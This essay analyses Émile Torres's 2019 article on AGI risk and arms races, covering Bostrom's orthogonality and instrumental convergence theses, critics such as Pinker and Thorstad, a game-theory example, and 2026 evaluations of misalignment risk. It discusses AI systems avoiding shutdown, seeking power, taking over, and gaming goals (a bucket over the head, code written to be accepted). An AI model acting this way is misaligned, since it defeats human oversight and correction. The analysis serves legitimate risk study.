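# Émile P. Torres's 2019 article "The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence"

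## The case for AI danger that Torres defended before 2019

Émile P. Torres, an American philosopher and historian of ideas, published *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* in April 2019 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres and now uses they/them pronouns, argued that AI with general abilities like a human's could destroy humanity and that an arms race to build it would be foolish. They had already made similar arguments for several years. They belonged to a small field that studies existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Torres later broke with much of that field and with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral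 priority.

Torres came to existential risk through religion. In INDY Week's *The End*, a March 2016 interview about their book of that name, they described a fundamentalist evangelical childhood full of talk about the Rapture and vividly remembered fearing that Bill Clinton was the Antichrist. The warnings in existential risk studies were somewhat similar but rested on science and evidence. Torres had by then studied philosophy and neuroscience. Danaylov (2023), in *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, adds that they worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on existential risk, and spent several months of 2019 as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Morality, foresight, and human flourishing* (2017), a survey of the field, Torres argued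 that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among humanity's highest moral priorities.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, not only in one domain such as chess. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. In early writing, Torres mostly discusses ASI, calling it "superintelligence", and treats AGI as the step before it. The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than humans does what humans want and does not harm them. Torres then saw alignment, the match between an AI's goals and human values, as the central part of that problem.

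### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard reason for doubting that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also be wise enough not to hurt anyone. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is fairly modest under that definition, because a good planner can look for the best means to any end, whether that is curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

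Bostrom also tried to make the thesis independent of disputes in moral philosophy. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a system might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them. He allowed some exceptions (a very dim system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal), and he presented the thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, not about how likely engineers are to build something with a dangerous goal. He based his view of that likelihood on a separate and more tentative judgement that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than concern for human welfare.

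His second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, because some means are useful for almost anything. He discussed five:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists tomorrow can do more for its goal;
- keeping its present final goals, since a future self with other goals would not pursue the current ones;
- better reasoning and more information;
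- better technology;
- more resources.

On this account, even a small goal can have large consequences. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count, and then to check that it counted correctly. It has no reason to stop as long as checking doesn't use up anything it values and it doesn't expect more value from doing something else.

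An agent may not find expansion worthwhile, however, if it lacks the technology to use extra resources easily or faces rivals of similar power. Bostrom thought that one could predict the general kinds of means an ASI would seek, but not its particular actions. He concluded that useful behaviour is a poor guarantee of safety. A pi-calculating machine may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, but its behaviour will change if it comes to expect more digits from a world without humans.

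### What Shermer and Pinker objected

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, did not believe any of this was an existential threat. He gave four reasons in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. First, he argued that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of "ifs", all of which must hold. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield's list: people must build human-equivalent AI, it must come to understand its own workings, it must improve itself into an ASI, it must start to consume resources, and people must fail to pull the plug. Second, he argued that AI had developed more slowly than forecasters predicted, which leaves time to add checks at each stage, including an off switch. Third, he accused the pessimists of a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. Fourth, he thought that a computer that "wants" to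 turn the world into paperclips would need emotions.

Shermer relied on the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker for the false-analogy objection. Pinker, who returned to the subject in a 2026 essay, complained in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that the pessimists "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate, and thought artificial minds might just as well solve problems without wanting to dominate anybody.

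Pinker also had a practical argument that does not depend on the psychology. Engineers put safeguards into table saws and space heaters without needing a new moral philosophy, and he thought it would be bizarre if roboticists did not do the same. An AI that pursued one goal, such as commandeering energy, so single-mindedly that it overrode another, such as human safety, would be a danger only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. He saw no sign of that, because progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and human-level AI had always been predicted to be 15 to 25 years away.

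Pinker's premise about goals is nearly the same as the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom both separate intelligence from motivation, but Pinker sees no reason to expect a drive to dominate, while Bostrom sees no reason to expect benevolence. They disagree because of instrumental convergence. If Bostrom is right about it, a machine could come to seek power without wanting power for its own sake. Pinker's point about safeguards raises the separate question of how much time people would have.

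### Torres's reply

Shermer expanded his argument the same year in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, written for Skeptic, and Torres attacked this version. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published by the Bulletin that October, rejected the charge of false analogy. Torres wrote that AI safety researchers constantly warn one another against projecting human traits onto machines, and that many of them worry precisely because an ASI's mind might work so differently from a human one that nobody could predict or understand its behaviour.

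Torres also wrote that no serious expert feared an "evil" machine. This was a little unfair to Shermer, who had explained earlier in his article that the AI in these scenarios is amoral rather than evil. In the reply's central illustration, people who build a suburb on top of an ant colony do not hate ants. They want houses, they have bulldozers, and the colony is in the way. Torres argued that an ASI with goals even slightly misaligned with human ones could cause human extinction because people were in its way. It would not need a robot body, since it could act through any electronic device or process within its reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites to the global economy.

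The analogy shows well enough that malice is unnecessary, but it assumes that the machine's project would use up something humans need and that its goals are already misaligned. The first assumption needs support from instrumental convergence, although Torres did not use the term. As for the second, ants had no say in what builders want, whereas people will design the AI, so the comparison holds only if the designers fail to give it the goals they intended.

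Torres thought attempts to give AI human values could easily fail, because those values are more complicated than they look. A passenger who gives a self-driving car the single goal of reaching the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and in legal trouble. The car also needs to avoid hitting people, making the passenger sick and cutting across farm fields, and the list has no obvious end. Getting most of the list right might not be enough. Torres compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to the one the caller wanted. Torres concluded that humanity may have to settle completely, rather than partly, what its values should be before AI reaches a human level. Philosophers have debated that question for more than 2,500 years without much agreement.

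Values may not behave like telephone numbers. A thermostat that is one degree off still keeps the room comfortable. The car example gives Torres some support, since leaving out one item ("don't run anyone over") can ruin the result however good the rest is. But it shows only that some small errors could be fatal. Demanding a complete answer in advance is reasonable only if nobody could correct the machine afterwards.

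Pinker later raised another objection to examples of this sort. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which Shermer quotes in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, he mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet "so imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The reckless car does look like a misunderstanding. The pessimists have a better reply in the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still not have that as its goal. Torres wrote a long critique of Pinker's chapter on existential threats. According to a passage reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, they thought the chapter attacked "a small village of straw men", on misaligned ASI among other topics.

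Shermer's article quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings would be unable to want anything, let alone fight off human resistance. Torres called this claim perhaps the worst error in the article. They answered that a bulldozer has no feelings but will wreck a city if someone wedges its throttle forward, and that a heat-seeking missile also finds its target without feelings. They took the missile example from Olle Häggström, another writer on existential risk. Bostrom had made a similar point about people, that most adults file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they care about, not because they have a drive to file.

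I think this disposes of the claim that feelings are necessary for goal-directed behaviour.

 

Shermer also quoted a further argument from Chorost, that an AI that wants things will live among people who reward and punish it, and will have to develop a moral sense to get by. The example of a shoe on a throttle doesn't answer this argument. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine answers it at least partly, because the machine behaves well only while doing so benefits it. Whether Chorost or Bostrom is right depends on whether being rewarded and punished by people would make an AI really care about them or only make it prudent.

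Shermer expected to see an ASI coming, because most technologies improve in small steps. Torres replied that computers process information so much faster than brains that an ASI could outpace any human attempt at control. Torres calculated that a simulated human brain could complete a doctorate, which takes people more than eight years on average, in "less than five minutes". They did not state the speed behind this figure, but it is consistent with a machine running a million times faster than a brain, which would get through eight years of work (about 4.2 million minutes) in a little over four minutes.

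The argument therefore depends on the assumption of a millionfold speed-up. Shermer himself had quoted that figure in Scientific American from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed only that such a brain was physically possible. With a thousandfold speed-up, the same doctorate would take about three days. Real doctoral work also involves experiments and other people, and a faster brain would not speed up either.

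Torres's other reason for expecting little warning was recursive self-improvement. They wrote that AIs, unlike cars, can create better versions of their own kind. If a program's main goal is to design more intelligent programs, each version may be better at making the next, which could produce an exponential rise in intelligence. Whether it does depends on how much each version improves on the last. If every version is 50 per cent more capable than the one before, ten rounds multiply the starting ability by about 58. If the gain starts at 50 per cent and halves each time, the total never reaches two and a half times the starting level. Torres offered no evidence about which pattern to expect and conceded that "No one really knows" the probability of an intelligence explosion. They did cite surveys of experts as suggesting that human-level AI was almost certain by the end of the century.

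The reply does not address Winfield's chain of "ifs". How reassuring the chain is depends on how likely each step is. Five steps with a 50 per cent chance each give a combined probability of about 3 per cent, while five steps at 90 per cent give about 59 per cent. Bostrom's theses are relevant to the last two steps, because an agent with almost any goal would have some reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. Torres had also told INDY Week that a very small probability can still create a significant risk if the consequences are massive.

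Torres still did not want humanity to give up on ASI. They agreed with Bostrom that the "default outcome" would be "doom", but added that if people solved the problem of controlling an algorithm smarter than any human, the future "could be brighter than ever before". In the chapter *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argued that new technologies were giving small groups enormous destructive power while weakening states' ability to enforce the law. The only plausible escape Torres could see was a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence.

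Torres was less certain than the word "doom" suggests. At the end of the reply to Shermer, they wrote that ASI "could very well turn out to be an over-hyped risk". But it also might not, and they asked for "thoughtful caution" because so much was at stake.

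## What the 2019 article argues

The Bulletin published *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* (Torres, 2019) on 29 April 2019 in volume 75, issue 3, a special issue on the global competition for AI dominance. In the 2017 reply to Shermer, Torres had explained why a superintelligence might destroy humanity without malice. In the 2019 article, Torres also considered what happens if states compete to build a general AI first.

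Other contributors to the issue doubted that there was an AI arms race. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the introduction by the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin (2019), called the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading, because AI is many technologies and most of their uses are probably not military. A longer extract from the introduction, which a blog reposted as *AI security* (2019), added that companies regularly share their research, so progress seldom stays in one country. The Cambridge researcher Heather Roff argued that describing competition in AI in military terms could push governments into policies that make a real conflict more likely. Chris Demchak, who studies cyberspace, saw a more intense rivalry between China and the United States but no new arms race.

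These objections mostly concern AI as it was in 2019. Torres's warning is about a race to AGI, although the abstract uses the vaguer term "AI arms race". An earlier paper on the same question, *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), more clearly distinguished a military race to build autonomous weapons and other specialised systems from a race to build the world's first AGI. States could run either race without the other.

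### The argument step by step

Torres gives the argument in compressed form in the abstract. Written out, it has five steps:

1. AGI is possible.
2. An AGI that nobody controls could, by default, annihilate humanity.
3. People therefore need to solve the control problem before the first AGI exists.
4. An arms race would almost certainly compromise safety precautions during research and development.
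5. An arms race could therefore be fatal to the whole human species, and would be "profoundly foolish".

In the abstract, Torres assumes that AGI is possible. The risk researcher Seth Baum counted 45 active AGI projects in a 2017 survey, including DeepMind and OpenAI. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a systematic review by McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), cites Torres's article alongside Baum for these projects. These projects show that many organisations thought AGI worth attempting, but they don't show that it can be built. States could race to build AGI even if it is impossible, but that would waste money rather than cause human extinction.

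The claim that an uncontrolled AGI could annihilate humanity needs more support than the same claim about ASI, because a machine only as capable as a person would be one more clever agent among billions. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, give two reasons to expect the gap between AGI and ASI to be short. A machine with human-level understanding would also have a computer's speed and memory, so it could memorise all of Wikipedia, and it might then improve itself. Torres may have had this stronger kind of machine in mind. McLean and colleagues cite the article, among other works, for the expectation that AGI will "exceed human intelligence in every aspect", which is close to what most of the field calls ASI.

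The demand to solve the control problem *before* the first AGI exists makes sense only if nobody could correct mistakes afterwards, and the same is true of Torres's earlier demand for a complete account of human values. According to McLean and colleagues, Bostrom thinks there will be only one chance, because an AGI that redesigns itself may soon make the original safeguards useless.

To link weaker precautions to extinction, Torres also has to assume that they make people more likely to lose control of the first AGI. This is plausible, but the effect could be small if control turns out to be so easy that even a hurried team manages it, or if nobody has any idea how to do it and even a careful team fails. Racing does the most damage when the problem is hard enough for people to fail at but tractable enough for extra care to help.

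The defence think tank CNAS (2021) made a similar point about precautions in military AI generally. It rejected the "arms race" label but warned that the mere perception of a race could lead states to cut corners on testing. Haste is therefore enough for Torres's argument, even if the label is wrong. Precautions may be poor even without a formal arms race. Baum found no identifiable engagement with safety in most of the 45 projects, and only nine of the 45 had military connections.

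Torres writes that a race "would almost certainly" compromise precautions but only that it "could" be fatal, so the near-certainty applies only to the first claim. Suppose a race has a 95 per cent chance of weakening precautions, weaker precautions raise the chance of losing control from 10 to 20 per cent, and losing control kills everyone half the time. The race then raises the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to just under 10. If weaker precautions raise the chance of losing control to only 11 per cent, the risk of extinction rises to about 5.5 per cent.

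Even half a percentage point of added risk is enormous when everyone's life is at stake. But whether racing is foolish also depends on the alternative. The argument shows that a world with a race is more dangerous than a world without one. A single government can't choose between those worlds, because it controls only whether it hurries, and its rival may hurry anyway.

### Why the Cold War is a poor guide

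Torres thought that a race to AGI might be much more dangerous than any earlier arms race, including the Cold War's. Under the Cold War logic of mutually assured destruction (MAD), a state that struck first could expect a retaliatory strike that would leave it as badly damaged as its rival. But if an AGI's goals matched the interests of one state, Torres argued, the result could be "a winner-take-all scenario". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* later drew much the same contrast, and warned that building more chips and bigger models in such a contest only brings the crash closer.

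MAD restrained the use of nuclear weapons far more than their production. According to Mecklin's introduction, there were 60,000 weapons in the 1980s, so the Cold War race was "kept in check" only in the sense that neither side attacked. This strengthens Torres's case because, accidents aside, a warhead does no harm until somebody decides to use it, while an AGI that nobody controls could be dangerous as soon as it is running. Deterring the other side from attacking would not reduce that danger.

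A winner-take-all outcome would be hard to achieve, because a loser with nuclear weapons could retaliate unless the AGI enabled the winner to find the loser's submarines, stop its missiles or paralyse its command. The winner would also need to stay ahead for long enough to do this, which is difficult if research spreads as freely as Mecklin described. Levin and Maas thought this openness might not last. They argued that once the remaining problems are mostly engineering, a rich state might pull ahead with a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

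Domination by the winner is a different danger from loss of control. It requires an AGI that does what its makers want, so somebody must have solved the control problem, at least for one government's purposes. An AGI aligned with one state could be a disaster for everybody else, whereas in 2017 Torres had mostly discussed alignment with human values in general. People in the losing countries might live under a power they could never resist, but they would be alive. If control fails, nobody wins, and the state that built the AGI may perish along with its rivals, so only loss of control supports the conclusion that a race could kill the whole species.

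The two dangers also give governments opposite incentives. A government that fears losing control of its own AGI has a reason to slow down, but one that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to hurry. Mecklin's introduction quotes Vladimir Putin as saying in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Torres's warning about domination could therefore encourage the race that Torres wanted to prevent. This concern resembles Roff's worry about military language, and it applies to Torres even if Roff is wrong about the label.

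### Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's version

Anand Ramamoorthy and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had also concluded that MAD would not be enough, even if humans kept control of their AGIs. Their reason was slightly different. They emphasised that an AGI would give its owners new ways to attack. A belligerent state could ask its AGI for the best way to wreck a rival's economy, or use it to spread code that takes over power grids and communication networks. On this account, deterrence can weaken even if nobody wins outright, because a threat of nuclear retaliation is not very convincing against an attack that is gradual or hard to trace.

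Torres also considers competitors other than states. Companies might compromise on safety to be first, and Torres notes that before the Challenger explosion, NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk of flying the space shuttle. Hackers might release an AGI out of ideology or curiosity, much as criminals released the WannaCry ransomware. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) offers little protection against these competitors, because there may be no country to retaliate against.

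According to McLean and colleagues, Torres wanted everyone involved to recognise how serious it would be to get AGI wrong, to cooperate, and not to cut corners on safety in order to build it first. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed institutions for this. They preferred a treaty and a single AGI project under a United Nations agency, modelled on the International Space Station. They also suggested a global watchdog with the legal power to freeze or end dangerous programmes, but thought it would be harder to create, since it is perhaps easier to get countries to build something together than to set up a body that forbids things.

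A joint project has its own problems. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy discuss a result by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves two owners with different beliefs. The best compromise between the owners gradually gives more weight to the one whose beliefs prove more accurate. A state that had better information, or that misled its partner, could therefore end up with most of the benefit.

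They also cite a 2013 model of AI races in which teams took greater risks when they knew more about each other's work. They reply that this would be a problem only if nations sought strategic advantage. That exception is large, because seeking strategic advantage is what makes the competition a race. They conclude that an AI arms race "most likely cannot be stopped, only managed".

### An example with two states

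If Torres is right, calling a race foolish may not help much. Each state could have good reasons to hurry even though both would be better off if neither did. The following example does not come from Torres.

Two states are building AGI, and each can either be careful or hurry. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one hurries and 30 per cent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, each state wins half the time if both made the same choice, but a state that hurried alone wins 80 per cent of the time. A win is worth 100 and a loss 0. The last two columns show what a state can expect on average, depending on how bad its leaders consider a catastrophe.

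| This state | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophe valued at 0 | Catastrophe valued at −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Hasty | Careful | 20% | 64 | 24 |
| Careful | Hasty | 20% | 16 | −24 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 30% | 35 | −25 |

For instance, a hasty state with a careful rival has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 when catastrophe counts as 0.

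Leaders who value catastrophe at 0 think that everyone's death is no worse than losing the race. Haste is better for them whatever the rival does, because they get 64 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival and 35 instead of 16 against a hasty one. If both sides reason this way, each gets 35, when both could have had 47.5 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful would not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise even if it were sure that the other would keep it.

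At −200, care is better whatever the rival does, though only by one point against a hasty rival (−24 against −25). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view.

Once leaders value catastrophe below −110, a state does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but only below −190 does it do better to be careful if its rival hurries. Between these values, each state does best by copying the other. At −150, for example, two careful states can each expect 40, and neither would gain by hurrying, but a state that expects its rival to hurry should hurry too. Inspections and treaties could help most in this range, because each state wants to be careful as long as it can trust the other to do the same.

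The gap between −110 and −190 also partly explains the appeal of a common argument for speed, described in TIME, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may decide the future. A state's own caution still reduces risk when its rival is hasty, but by 10 percentage points rather than the 15 it removes when its rival is careful.

Changing the prize can have the same effect as changing how leaders feel about catastrophe. McLean and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, who modelled the AGI race as a contest in which no competitor recovers the effort it puts in, win or lose. Among other things, the study recommended a second prize, so that the contest does not end with one dominant AGI. In the two-state example, if losing is worth 70 instead of 0, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, even for leaders who value catastrophe at 0.

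This assumes that leaders know the risks. Suppose they value catastrophe at −200 but wrongly believe that its probability is 5 per cent if both states are careful, 6 per cent if one is hasty and 7 per cent if both are, when the true figures are 5, 20 and 30. Haste then looks better to them whatever the rival does (an expected payoff of about 63 against 37.5 if the rival is careful, and 32.5 against about 7 if it is hasty). Both states hurry, and both face the true risk of 30 per cent. The pressure leaders feel to race therefore depends on how bad they think a shared catastrophe would be and whether they believe it could happen.

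McLean and colleagues list the "dangers of AI denialism" among the risks that Torres discusses in the article, and mistaken beliefs of this kind are one reason denial could matter. Pinker had objected to the word three months earlier. In an email that a blog published as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he complained that Torres used "denialism" to borrow some of the force of "climate denialism". Pinker had a point, because people who deny climate change reject a large body of measurements, whereas nobody in 2019 could measure the danger from a machine that did not exist. But the example doesn't need the word, since it works equally well if leaders underestimate the risk in good faith.

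### How researchers used the article

McLean and colleagues searched three academic databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed work on the risks of AGI. They found 136 papers, and after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers and checking bibliographies, they kept 16, including Torres's article. They classed it as one of eight philosophical discussions, while five of the other papers used some form of modelling. They cite Torres when they define AGI as a machine that surpasses humans in every respect, and also for the idea that an AGI would be an autonomous agent able to learn without supervision.

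McLean and colleagues' main criticism of this literature is that most of the 16 papers, including Torres's, discuss AGI in general without specifying a particular system. They considered this a significant limitation because no one can accurately forecast the risks from a machine without knowing what it can do, what tasks it will perform and what goals it may have.

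## How the article's argument stands in 2026

Some of Torres's premises look stronger in 2026 because researchers now have real systems to examine. Philosophers still dispute the inference that a very capable machine would be deadly.

### Is AGI possible?

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before the American company Anthropic released it in June. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had been beyond every public model METR had evaluated, and METR had no tasks hard enough to find the model's upper limit. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

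These results make it harder to dismiss Torres's first premise, but they don't prove that AGI is possible, since a system can write excellent software and still be bad at deciding what is worth doing. Much of the debate is now about when AGI might arrive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, includes widely different timelines. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

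There is also some evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development, as Torres expected in 2017. In November, AP (2026) reported on an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. One doubling is not enough to show whether the gains will compound or run out.

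### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

Torres's second premise, that an uncontrolled AGI could by default annihilate humanity, relies on Bostrom's two theses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon think the usual argument equivocates on "intelligence". The argument combines the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control with the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence (like human intelligence, but more of it) in the first and instrumental intelligence (the ability to find means to a given goal) in the second. If the word changes meaning between the two claims, the conclusion does not follow.

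If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both cases, then the machine can do what people do, including reflecting on its goals and revising them, just as a person brought up to count grains of sand might one day wonder why they do it.

Suppose instead that it is instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go better than any human already have plenty of this in one domain, and they threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of those thoughts could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

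Müller and Cannon's objection makes it harder to defend Bostrom's suggestion that a superb planner might be unable to understand moral facts. A superintelligence by definition exceeds humans in almost every domain, presumably including ethics. A machine that couldn't understand moral facts could still be very dangerous. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they end by warning that they could well be wrong.

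Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could think about its goals, but it would need some standard for judging them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips would result from each choice. By that standard, it would usually keep its current goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine changed its goal, the first machine would change it, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

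He similarly argues that the Go program can consider the proposition that killing everyone is bad, just as a person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and that it will reject the proposition if "bad" means winning fewer games.

This works well for a machine with one fixed final goal, but part of the dispute is whether a superintelligence would have such a goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip machine couldn't discover a worthier aim. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser, and he admits to some circularity here.

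Häggström also describes a way Müller and Cannon could be right. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and even if they did, that might not save anyone. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, the machine could have good reason to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

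Häggström concludes that the possibility of such a morality lowers the risk without removing it. He puts existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent. This is an overall estimate, so it is not directly comparable with Torres's premise, which is about an AGI that nobody controls. Still, orthogonality only establishes that a superintelligence *could* have a terrible goal, and a claim about what happens "by default" also needs support for how likely that is.

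### Would it seek enough power to destroy humanity?

The argument needs a reason to think catastrophe is likely, and instrumental convergence is supposed to provide it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have proved much less than they need. They have good grounds for saying that power would help with many goals. Showing that many agents will pursue power is harder, and showing that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity is harder still. Thorstad calls this last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

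One defence appeals to misalignment, since training often produces goals that nobody intended. For example, an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head, and another that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but no threat to anyone. A catastrophe requires a machine that places very little value on not disempowering humanity, or that values something else enough to outweigh it.

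He also thinks language models are less likely than simple systems to take a badly worded goal literally. He told GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, which it refused to do on moral grounds. A system with that much understanding would probably also avoid the mistake in Torres's 2017 example of a self-driving car that makes its passenger sick.

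A chatbot's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power. Brundage points out that it is getting easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to ensure that they care. He notes that AI systems sometimes write code that they expect people to accept instead of code that solves the problem. But cheating on a coding problem is very different from overthrowing humanity, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument that connects them.

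A second defence is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with nine places, in any of which it can stay forever. If we assign ten different rewards to these ten outcomes in every possible order, switching off earns the highest reward in only a tenth of the orders. In the other nine tenths, the agent has reason to avoid being switched off.

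Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that the theorem doesn't show that one requires the other. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. In the example, we could replace the single "off" state with 20 harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different flocks of sheep. The best outcome is then one of these states in 20 cases out of 29, or about 69 per cent. If most agents really would choose them, engineers could easily fix the problem by adding such states. If a clever agent would see that the 20 states are much the same, counting outcomes is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

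His last objection seems to me the most important.

Real agents don't get their values by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make his preference a matter of luck. An AI's values similarly depend on its training and its ability to learn.

This moves the dispute back to the control problem. Torres's "by default" claim is wrong if ordinary training gives machines even moderately decent values, but Torres could be right, even without a theorem to prove it, if training often fails in ways that get worse as machines become more capable. The two also disagree about how much proof a warning needs. Thorstad wants an argument strong enough to justify the attention that governments now give to existential risk, while Torres had held that even a small probability matters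 when the consequences are massive.

### Pinker's return and METR's review

Steven Pinker, whose views on AI Torres had attacked, returned to the subject on 23 November 2026 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander helped to write. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence appears to be aligned, cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. This ending resembles Torres's ant colony example, but it includes dates. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

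Pinker connects the dispute to the scepticism in *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. He also points out that 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely year, was only about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later. A missed date would count against the forecast's timing more than against its account of why an AI might kill people. Faster progress since 2015 also weakens Pinker's case for calm from that year, which relied partly on progress being slow.

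Evaluators have meanwhile tried to estimate the danger from existing models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

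The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. The conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about AGI, because if a machine is safe only while it is too weak to do much harm, its safety is no evidence that a stronger one would be safe. Brundage predicted in 2025 that this kind of reassurance would not last much longer.

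### Is racing self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the prospect of a winner-take-all outcome to argue against racing to ASI. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build ASI will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

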